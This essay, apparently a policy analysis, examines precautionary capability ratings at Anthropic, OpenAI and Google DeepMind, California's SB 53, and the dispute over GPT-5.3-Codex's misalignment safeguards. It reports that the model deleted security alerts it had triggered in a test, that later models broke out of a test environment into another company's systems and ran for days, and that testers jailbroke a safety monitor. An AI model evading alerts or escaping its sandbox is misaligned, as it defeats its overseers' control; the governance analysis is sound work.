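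A more basic problem is that the trial measured an average, which can hide a large effect on the few unusual people who pose the danger. Suppose one novice in 50 is unusually able and persistent, and a model raises that person's chance of success from 10% to 60% while leaving everyone else at 5%. The average would rise only from 5.1% to 6.1%, and a group of 77 would include one or two such people. OpenAI's threshold refers to "a novice" without specifying whether that means a typical novice or the most capable one.

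Hong and colleagues checked whether AI helped some participants more than others. Participants with stronger reasoning skills or more biology experience gained no more than the rest, and heavy users did no better than light users. But they could check this only for growing cells, because too few participants succeeded at the other tasks. The setting may also have made success easier than it would be for an attacker, who would first have to obtain a laboratory and materials. The trial makes it less likely that OpenAI's models had crossed the threshold in mid-2025, but it doesn't make the safeguards unreasonable, because a single success could kill thousands of people.

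### How the exception became the default

By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, OpenAI was routinely rating its models High in biology. When it introduced the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it said it was treating the model as High "like other recent models." It used the same phrase for GPT-5.2-Codex and in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). In March, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gave no reason for the biology rating beyond continuity with the previous model, and it no longer included the admission that there was no definitive evidence.

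OpenAI also extended the rating to cheaper models. In May, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) applied it to the company's line of fast models for the first time. In July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applied it to all three models in a new family, including the cheapest.

As the rating became routine, OpenAI's wording for it became inconsistent. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), on a model for biological research, says in its introduction that the evaluations "met our threshold for High capability", but later says only that OpenAI is "treating" the model as High. OpenAI also used different safeguards for this model. It trained the model to answer sophisticated biology questions and relied on trusted access for vetted organisations instead of blocking answers in real time.

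The same inconsistency appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). OpenAI first wrote that it had determined Astra reaches High in biology, then wrote that the results meant it should treat the model as High as a precaution. Astra scored above OpenAI's marker on three of four tests, but OpenAI thought two of those three might have become too easy to be informative. On the fourth, repairing faulty protocols, Astra scored 41%, below the 54% marker.

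One of the three passes depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. On the test of hands-on knowledge, Astra answered 63% of the 60 questions correctly, below the 80% marker. OpenAI counts refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct so that safety training can't hide a model's abilities, which raised Astra's score to 90%. The method is cautious, but the more a model refuses, the harder it is to show that it is below the threshold. OpenAI could avoid this by testing a version that doesn't refuse, as it did for the Critical threshold.

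OpenAI added that further laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". Hong and colleagues published their results six months after their trial ended, and by then OpenAI had released several newer models.

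## Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and what other developers did

Google DeepMind had tried to settle in advance what to do when tests were inconclusive, while Anthropic and OpenAI decided case by case. In the first version of its framework, in May 2024, it planned to build an "adequate safety buffer" into its early-warning tests. It aimed to repeat the tests whenever effective compute had grown sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning.

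Google DeepMind now uses the term "alert threshold" for the point at which a test triggers a warning. A model at this threshold might reach the critical capability level before the next round of testing. Under version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), in force from February to September 2025, an alert required the company to assess how close the model was to the critical level and draw up a response plan. Most plans would centre on extra safeguards. The company might put the model on hold if the available safeguards were not good enough, or only do more testing if the model was still far from the critical level.

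### How wide the margin has to be

An alert threshold has to allow for how much models will improve before the next test and how far off a test result can be. In the earlier example, Heron's developer set its threshold at 20 points of uplift. If new models gain one point a month, the developer tests every six months, and each result is accurate to within 5 points, the alert threshold should be 20 − 6 − 5 = 9 points. Heron's measured uplift of 10 points would set off the alert, although it is only half the critical level.

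But Heron's small trial was accurate only to within 22 points. With a test that imprecise, the alert threshold would have to be 20 − 6 − 22 = −8 points, so even a model that gave novices no help would trigger it. A margin in the rules therefore doesn't remove the need for good tests. If the tests are poor, a margin wide enough to be safe triggers the alert for every model, and a narrower one may give no warning.

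### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a reasoning model, on 1 August 2025. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company left open whether it had also reached the critical level. At the time, a model reached that level if it could significantly assist an attacker with few resources and substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties.

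Deep Think outscored earlier Gemini models on every biology and chemistry benchmark in the card. Specialists who graded its longer answers often found more detail than before, but the answers did not consistently get an attacker past the hardest steps. The alert rested mainly on the judgement of 15 experts, eight from the company and seven from outside, who worked through attack scenarios with the model and then estimated how much it would raise an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. Their estimates of the chance of success without the model varied, but they thought the model helped substantially more than web searches in some stages of an attack. Outside testers, who had only interim results, found occasional errors that a user would need expertise to notice. OpenAI's experts had made a similar point about ChatGPT agent two weeks earlier.

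Because it could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level, Google DeepMind took what it called a "precautionary approach" and launched the model with additional safeguards:

- Training and system-level controls block answers that would materially help with an attack, and rate limits slow down anyone trying to extract them piece by piece.
- An automated system reviews usage after the fact and passes suspicious conversations to human reviewers, including weapons specialists.
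- The company can disable the accounts of people who seriously misuse the model.
- Testers keep trying to jailbreak the safeguards, and the company uses the results to improve them.

Google DeepMind did not need to upgrade its security against theft. For this critical level, its framework recommended only the second of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, and the company's controls already matched it. Anthropic had needed more than 100 new controls for ASL-3. Google DeepMind therefore had to do less to take the precaution, partly because it had set a lower standard.

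Version 2.0 of the framework required a full safeguards process for models "reaching a CCL" (a critical capability level), but did not specify what should happen when a model might have reached one. The process included a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough, which an internal council had to approve before general release. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case for Deep Think and had the council review it. It described this as following the framework, although the framework, read literally, didn't yet require it. The additional safeguards are harder to call over-compliance, because Google DeepMind had told readers in the framework to expect them after most alerts.

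### The later Gemini models

Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) stated that further analysis had confirmed Deep Think was below the critical level. The report gave this finding in half a sentence and did not include the supporting results. Anthropic never settled the same question for Opus 4.

The report also turned the handling of Deep Think into a rule by adding a rule-out test to the alert threshold. If Google DeepMind cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it labels the model accordingly and applies safeguards.

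Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold for weapons, although it beat Deep Think on a DNA cloning benchmark and showed no significant change on virology troubleshooting. By then, Google DeepMind had redefined the critical level to cover uplift that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale" in specified scenarios, so the assessment now depends less on technical knowledge alone. Google DeepMind also had evidence for the lower rating, including experts' finding that the model mostly saved attackers time and early results from a laboratory trial with novices. Outsiders can't tell how much of the change in rating came from better evidence and how much from the new definition.

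Google DeepMind kept the weapons safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, although the model was below even the alert threshold. This is the clearest case of over-compliance among the Gemini models. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) had already described applying safeguards before models reach critical levels as part of the company's standard development process.

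In cybersecurity, the alert system worked much as intended. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold earlier in 2025, and Google DeepMind responded with safeguards and more frequent testing. On a set of 12 hard hacking challenges, the best result rose from 6 with the Gemini 2.5 models to 11 with Gemini 3 Pro, which put Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold. The company had expected these challenges to become too easy and had commissioned 13 harder ones that simulate complete attacks. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them, so Google DeepMind concluded that it was below the critical level.

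Google also limited who could use the Gemini 4 models. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 September that the company was withholding Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being. Ginzburg's *Google unveils a new AI model but is in no hurry to release it* (2026), a Hebrew article on the Israeli news site ynet, reported that Google gave access to security experts and selected partners. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a trusted access programme called Fairwind. A month later, Google offered Gemini 4 Carbon to cyber defenders first, according to Constantin's *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (2026).

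Limiting a launch can be a way of meeting the requirements of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* rather than an added restriction. In version 3.1 (2026), the current edition, the size of a deployment is one of the factors that determine whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Is a written margin easier to predict and check?

In principle, a written margin has advantages over a precautionary rating. Everyone knows beforehand that the developer will act before its model reaches the critical level, and the developer can do so without implying that the model is dangerous. The developer also has less opportunity to decide how cautious to be after seeing the results.

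Google DeepMind's margin provides only part of this. The company published Gemini 3 Pro's hacking scores but not the score that sets off the alert. The weapons alert for Deep Think depended on a survey of experts, and the company kept the scenarios secret to avoid helping attackers. Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind may also respond to an alert by moving the alert threshold, if the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable if the old test has become too easy, but it means an alert doesn't commit the company to any particular safeguard.

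Outsiders could check Anthropic's case-by-case rating of Opus 4 more easily because Anthropic had published which scores would concern it. Readers could ask why Sonnet 4 did not get the stricter tier too. Published numbers matter more for outside checking than whether the margin is in the policy.

A GovAI researcher reached a similar view in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The researcher welcomes a new, lower set of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, which require a proportionate response to significant but less than severe risks, but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement and for not explaining where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. The framework also does not specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

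### Have precautionary ratings become a norm?

Three leading developers took similar steps within ten weeks in 2025. Precautionary ratings are an industry norm only if companies also expect them of each other and face criticism for not using them.

| Developer | Model | What it found in biology | What it applied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, 22 May | Could not rule out the threshold | ASL-3 |
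| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent, 17 July | No definitive evidence of the threshold | Safeguards for High capability |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 1 August | Alert reached, critical level undecided | Additional safeguards and a safety case |
| xAI | Grok 4, card dated 20 August | Abilities well above expert baselines | System prompt on top of safety training |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the most informative comparison. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company named the model's expert-level biology as its area of highest concern. It reported adding protections through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. A month later, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) described a policy of refusing clearly harmful requests, with particular emphasis on weapons. These are safeguards against the same danger, but xAI did not present them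 as a stricter tier applied in case the model had crossed a threshold. By April 2026, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), it was assessing weapons, cyber and manipulation risks under its own framework. Such testing is a precondition for a precautionary rating, but doesn't amount to one.

There is no well-documented case of a precautionary rating by Meta, Amazon, Microsoft or the leading Chinese developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Some of them may still have acted early, since a company can filter biology questions without announcing it. The usual safeguards, such as classifiers and account bans, would achieve little for open-weight models because users can run the models without them. An equally cautious open-weight developer would have to withhold the weights or try to remove the dangerous knowledge during training.

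The evidence that companies expect such caution from each other is mixed. Teran praised OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent High and treated the decision as an example for others to follow, which suggests that people did not yet expect it. In 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The 2026 version lets the company consider whether a rival's public model has the same capability and weaker safeguards, because releasing its own model would then add less risk. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it would weaken a norm of caution. Under such a norm, a developer with weaker safeguards should face pressure to strengthen them, but here a rival's weaker safeguards give Google DeepMind a reason to relax its own.

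Critics have mostly faulted companies for breaking commitments. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that experts feared companies were backsliding after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card and OpenAI published its card for Deep Research weeks late. The complaints about Anthropic's security standard a month later also concerned a commitment the company had changed. Publishing safety tests is therefore closer to a norm than precautionary rating is. If precautionary rating were a norm, critics would complain that a company had followed its own rules but should have done more.

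Precautionary ratings are thus an established practice at three leading companies, but not an industry norm.

### Imitation or similar models?

The three companies may have copied each other, or their models may have reached similar abilities at the same time. The timing suggests the second explanation. Anthropic decided in early 2025 to protect its next top model, and OpenAI described its models as on the cusp of the High level in April. Both did so before there was any precautionary rating to copy. Google DeepMind had planned its alert system a year earlier, and its safeguards for Deep Think followed principles it had published that April. Google DeepMind also used SecureBio's virology questions, and SecureBio tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI, so the companies' warnings were similar partly because their tests were similar.

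The models' similar abilities explain the developers' warnings better than they explain the developers' responses. Grok 4 belonged to the same generation as o3 and Deep Think, and it scored 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, compared with 20.3% for o3 and 34.8% for Deep Think. xAI had noticed Grok 4's strength in biology but chose a different response. Whether a developer makes a precautionary rating also depends on whether it has a tiered framework and is used to applying it.

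Companies may have imitated one another in how they described their decisions. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework had no rule for cases where it could not rule out that a model had reached a weapons threshold. Anthropic used that reasoning in May, Google DeepMind used it for Deep Think in August, and by November it was Google DeepMind's stated rule. This is weak evidence of imitation, since cautious people with inconclusive tests might well choose the same words. Stronger evidence would be a company adopting stricter safeguards soon after its rivals did, for a model that had not reached an alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro comes close in biology, but Google DeepMind was keeping safeguards it had already built.

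By autumn 2026, government pressure was another possible reason for a company to restrict a model. Ginzburg pointed out that Google announced the limited launch of Gemini 4 Argon two days after President Trump had gathered AI executives to sign a joint safety agreement. The timing alone doesn't establish whether Google restricted the model mainly because of its own tests, its rivals' example or the government's attention.

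## GPT-5.3-Codex and California's safety law, February 2026

On 1 January 2026, California began legally requiring the largest AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Five weeks later, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking the new law by leaving out some of the safeguards its framework set for that level. If a developer treats a model as past a threshold without having found that it is, must it do everything the framework requires above that threshold? The question had mattered little in 2025, but the dispute gave it legal weight.

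### What SB 53 requires

The law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control.

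The framework has to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, and the danger that a model used inside the company will get around its oversight. But the law lets each company set its own thresholds and choose its own safeguards. A company may also change its framework, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of the other steps it took to follow the framework.

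SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages that risk, and whether a large developer has complied with its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. As worded, the exemption covers only statements, so a company that honestly misreads its framework could still violate the duty to comply with it.

California's Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025), with a maximum of $1 million per violation. Lawmakers had reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

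### The first High rating in cybersecurity

Under OpenAI's framework, a model has High capability in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. In November 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High but expected its models to cross the threshold soon.

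OpenAI used three tests to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High capability. They covered the skills OpenAI had found in past cyberattacks that caused severe harm: discovering advanced exploits, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to attack many targets or avoid detection. OpenAI regarded passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for High capability. Earlier models had each failed at least one. GPT-5.3-Codex passed them all, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached it.

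| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Simulated networks | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |
| Irregular: network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 52% | 53% |

On OpenAI's remaining test, a set of professional hacking puzzles, the two models performed equally well. Most of the improvement therefore came from the simulated networks, where a model has to plan an attack and carry out every step. OpenAI counted a scenario as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of 16 attempts. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alarms, found a key in a log file, and used it to delete the alerts. After OpenAI closed that loophole, the model failed the scenario.

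The simulated networks were easier than the targets in OpenAI's definition of High. They contained less clutter than real networks and did not yet simulate a hardened target with defenders who might interrupt an attack. The model also solved none of the multi-stage attacks in a separate set from Irregular, an outside security company. On Irregular's other tests, GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not treated as High, did at least as well as the new model.

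These mixed results justify OpenAI's cautious wording, but they don't clearly show that the rating was voluntary. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that a model is below High if its scores stay below the markers set in advance. GPT-5.3-Codex had passed every marker, so the group's obvious options were to find that it was High or to order more research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful than the company's researchers, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

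OpenAI adapted its refusal training and two-stage monitoring from its biology safeguards and tracked suspicious behaviour by account. It required users who often did risky but legitimate work to verify their identity through a trusted access programme, and it sent some risky requests to a weaker model.

The monitor caught 78% of the dangerous user prompts and 89% of the dangerous answers in a deliberately difficult set of examples. Most of what it flagged was not dangerous. Hired testers spent 1,375 hours attacking the monitor on earlier models and found six universal jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute, which tested GPT-5.3-Codex itself, developed one in about 10 hours. OpenAI still judged the protection sufficient, partly because it expected to detect people who used such jailbreaks and to fix the ones that became public.

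### The Midas Project's allegation

These safeguards protect against people who misuse the model. OpenAI's framework also calls for safeguards against misalignment, which means that the model itself pursues aims its developer did not intend, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The Midas Project based its allegation on these, as Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported:

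1. For models with High cyber capability, the framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" when the company uses them internally on a large scale.
2. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity.
3. OpenAI did not appear to have put the required safeguards against misalignment in place.

If all three points are right, OpenAI failed to follow its framework, and SB 53 made that a violation of the law.

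OpenAI's account supports the third point. The company had been monitoring its employees' use of Codex models for five months, but reviewed the activity only afterwards. It acknowledged that this monitoring did not prevent harm in the way an adequate safeguards report for internal use would require.

OpenAI disputed the first point, saying the requirement applies only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in a future version. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated long-range autonomy, citing indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts.

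Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the Midas Project's side and reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion.

### Which reading fits the framework?

OpenAI's framework does use the words "in conjunction with" in its description of the risk. The company explains there that a model that also has long-range autonomy might get past its sandboxes and monitoring, which would undermine OpenAI's ability to control every other risk. The next column of the same table lists the required safeguards, with no condition about autonomy.

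There is still a reasonable case for OpenAI's reading. The safeguards are meant to address the risk described beside them, and a model that cannot act for long without direction is less likely to escape or commit sabotage. Another part of the framework, on long-range autonomy, calls for a misalignment safeguards report for any model with High capability in any field. Read literally, that would have covered the models OpenAI had treated as High in biology since July 2025, so OpenAI may well have meant it only for models that also had long-range autonomy.

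The appendix on misalignment safeguards is much harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. The first way it lists to meet the standard is to show that the model cannot act autonomously. If the requirement applied only to models that can act autonomously, no model could meet it this way. The more natural reading is that High cyber capability triggers the requirement, and that OpenAI can satisfy it by showing that the model is not autonomous enough to be dangerous.

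The two readings differ mainly in whether OpenAI must show that the model lacks long-range autonomy. On the Midas Project's reading it must, while on OpenAI's reading it needs the safeguards only once the model has that ability. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy, and wrote only that it did "not yet have evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous enough for the scenario it feared.

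However, OpenAI itself thought the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model produce new results after tens of hours of analysis. These observations make it harder to rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could run an attack without direction, though they don't prove it.

OpenAI had therefore treated the model as a hacking risk because it could not rule that risk out, but had required something closer to positive proof before treating its autonomy the same way. The framework did not explain why the two standards should differ. The rating was less cautious than it sounded, because OpenAI took the precaution against misuse by customers but not against misbehaviour by the model.

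The framework's loose wording gives OpenAI another possible defence. The requirement appears in a column headed "guidelines", although the entries use the word "require". Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* that the document does not firmly commit OpenAI to any safeguards. But if OpenAI relied on this defence, it would be conceding that it promises very little in the framework.

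### What happened after the complaint

The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Nolan returned to the dispute in July, in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models …* (2026), and mentioned no enforcement action.

By then, OpenAI's argument about autonomy no longer applied to its newest models. During a cybersecurity test that month, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken out of OpenAI's test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They reportedly operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that such models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The incident doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February, but it means that even OpenAI's narrower reading would probably require misalignment safeguards for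 the later models.

Meanwhile, in May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to replace the Preparedness Framework as its framework under California law. It kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond its legal obligations. The new document repeats the definition of High cyber capability almost word for word, under the name Tier 2, but it omits the disputed requirement and does not tie specific safeguards against misuse or misalignment to that tier. Instead, OpenAI promises measures suited to the model's capability and deployment, and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

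Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic had made a similar division, designating a new Frontier Compliance Framework as its document under the law and keeping the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. Gallagher criticised the compliance framework for defining levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them.

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep two documents. California and the European Union define severe risks differently from OpenAI, and a company may want to experiment with stricter practices without risking a fine for every failure. Anthropic's decision came before the Midas Project's complaint, so the complaint cannot have prompted it. But with the documents separated, a precautionary rating under either company's voluntary policy no longer clearly triggers a legal duty to apply that policy's safeguards.

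OpenAI had promised to clarify its Preparedness Framework. It was still preparing a new version in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### Should a precautionary rating be binding?

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for systems that "reach" High capability, and OpenAI had not found that GPT-5.3-Codex did. The company could therefore have answered the Midas Project by arguing that it owed none of the safeguards and was applying some of them by choice. It did not make this argument in its reported replies. The argument would have been awkward because *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's guide for Codex users, said the company was treating the model as High under its framework, "which requires additional safeguards".

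If such ratings are binding, developers increase their legal risk by being cautious. Two developers could have models with the same inconclusive test results. The one that treats its model as High must apply the full set of safeguards and risks a fine if any is missing, while the one that decides its model is probably below High has no extra obligations. The Midas Project could make its accusation against OpenAI only because OpenAI had given the model the higher rating.

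How much this deters developers depends on the framework's rule for doubtful cases. Under a rule-out test, the second developer would also be breaking its framework, so enforcement would support caution. The perverse incentive arises where the developer may choose either rating, which OpenAI's framework came close to allowing. The fine itself is probably a minor consideration. Gallagher compares the $1 million maximum with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation. A delayed launch, publicity from a lawsuit and the cost of building the missing safeguards would matter more.

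If precautionary ratings are not binding, a developer can announce that it treats a model as High and then choose which of the corresponding safeguards to apply. Customers and officials may assume that it has applied them all. OpenAI disclosed its narrower interpretation when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, but in a note near the end of a long technical document. At the beginning, it had written that the rating was "activating the associated safeguards".

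Even then, SB 53 bans false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, regardless of which document is the official framework. A developer that claims to have a safeguard it lacks may be violating that ban. The law could therefore hold developers to the safeguards they describe, even if it did not hold them to the whole tier. This helps only if they describe the safeguards precisely, because a statement like "We treat this model as High" is too vague to be clearly false.

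### Stating the duties in advance

Developers could avoid much of the problem by stating in their frameworks what a precautionary rating commits them to. The sensible default is to apply every safeguard in the tier, because a model that may be past the threshold may also pose all the risks that the tier addresses. A developer that omits a safeguard should name it, explain why, and specify what evidence would change that decision.

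For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could have stated at the outset that it was applying the security controls and the safeguards against misuse, but not those against misalignment. It could then have named a test result or a length of unsupervised work that would trigger the misalignment safeguards. Critics might still have disagreed with the decision, but they would have been arguing about the model's autonomy instead of the wording of a table.

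Lawmakers could reduce the penalty for caution by specifying that a precautionary rating is not an admission that the model has crossed the threshold. They could also give developers a short period to add the missing safeguards. Without a deadline, a developer could keep calling its ratings precautionary and never apply all of the tier's safeguards. This is a real risk because Anthropic never settled whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold, and OpenAI kept "treating" models as High in biology for more than a year. A developer should have to determine within a fixed time whether its model has crossed the threshold, or else apply the full tier.

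SB 53 lets a company publish a change to its framework up to 30 days after making it, so outsiders may learn of a weaker rule only after the company has released a model under it. California could require companies to publish any change before they release a model that depends on it. Johnston also pointed out how little the law demands, since OpenAI was free to revise its framework as long as it followed the existing version until then.

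None of this would help if companies kept their detailed commitments out of the document that the law enforces. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on implementing SB 53, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. More detailed requirements would make it harder for companies to move every specific promise into a voluntary policy, but officials would then have to decide which safeguards belong in the binding framework. Gallagher would give that job to an independent body under government supervision, modeled on the board that writes American accounting standards.

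## Anthropic's rewritten policy and the effect on threshold discipline

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 and published a review of how the old policy had worked. Anthropic concluded that applying stricter safeguards to models that might not need them had improved its own safeguards but had given other companies and governments little reason to act.

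### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had hoped in 2023 that its thresholds would make staff build safeguards in time, because the next model could not launch without them. It had also hoped that if a model crossed a threshold, it would have evidence to show other companies and governments, for instance that the model could support the production of a biological weapon from start to finish. Anthropic needed their help most at the highest thresholds, because it doubted that one company could provide the necessary protections alone.

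Inside the company, the policy largely worked. Anthropic credits it with the development of the ASL-3 classifiers. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explains that stopping jailbreaks requires many teams, including those that run production systems, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers block, and work with the partners that host Claude. He says these teams had other priorities, and a public goal backed by leadership got them to cooperate. Karnofsky is still unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

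Outside the company, the thresholds had much less effect. Anthropic's models had entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", in which tests can neither rule out a serious risk nor establish one. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, but it admitted that not knowing whether its models were dangerous gave it "a weak external case" for asking its rivals to do the same. Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness and economic growth, so clearer evidence might not have achieved much.

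Karnofsky thinks it was a mistake to assume a single threshold, because a developer loses the ability to show that its model is safe long before it can convince sceptics that the model is dangerous. Anthropic lost that ability in May 2025, when it activated ASL-3. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects such gaps to last a long time. In the meantime, a cautious developer bears the burden of its safeguards without the collective response that the thresholds were meant to prompt.

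### What version 3.0 changed

Under the old policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards. Many people understood this as a firm promise to pause. But as GovAI pointed out, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections.

Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0 of its policy. It argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

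| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards not ready | Do not train or deploy, with an exception if rivals are less careful | Promises delay in only two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Models that could help novices make known weapons | ASL-3 | ASL-3 or better |
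| Security against state-backed theft | Expected at higher tiers | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Doubtful cases | Act as though the model has passed the threshold | No general rule |

Anthropic promises to delay in only two narrow situations. In one, it has a clear lead in developing extremely capable models. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and no more expensive to adopt.

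Anthropic introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates, to replace the pressure created by its old promise. It calls the goals "ambitious, yet achievable", and missing one does not oblige it to stop anything. One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that does at least as well as all the participants in its reward scheme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company achieved this in October 2026, almost three months early. This is some evidence that a company can meet safety goals without the threat of a pause, although Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself.

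Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. The company must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Outside experts must review a report that covers a "highly capable" model if Anthropic redacts so much of the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions.

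The lack of a single rule for doubtful cases matters most for precautionary ratings. Version 2.2 had a single rule-out test, while version 3.0 handles doubt differently for different dangers. Its sabotage threshold is cautious, covering models for which serious sabotage is "plausible". Its threshold for automated AI research is much closer to requiring positive proof, because it applies once Anthropic determines that a model meets it.

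Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it said explicitly that it might pause even where the policy did not require it, and later that month it gave the Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May it rewrote the threshold for novel weapons, which now depends on whether a model could replace the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. In July it stopped promising the full Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees now receive the full text, and the others get a version with minimal redactions.

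### Automated AI research, from Opus 4.5 to a declared crossing

Anthropic ran into the same ambiguity with AI research, which it could not resolve with a laboratory trial. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic was already finding it harder to rule out that a model could replace an entry-level researcher, so it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. This was sensible because it is much easier to tell whether a new model outperforms an old one than whether it could replace a junior researcher, so outsiders could check whether Anthropic owed them a report.

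Claude Opus 4.6 met that condition in February 2026, and Anthropic published the report. METR (2026) reviewed it with access to the unredacted text, and Anthropic sent METR a revised version by 3 March. Anthropic therefore took a precaution without giving the model a precautionary rating.

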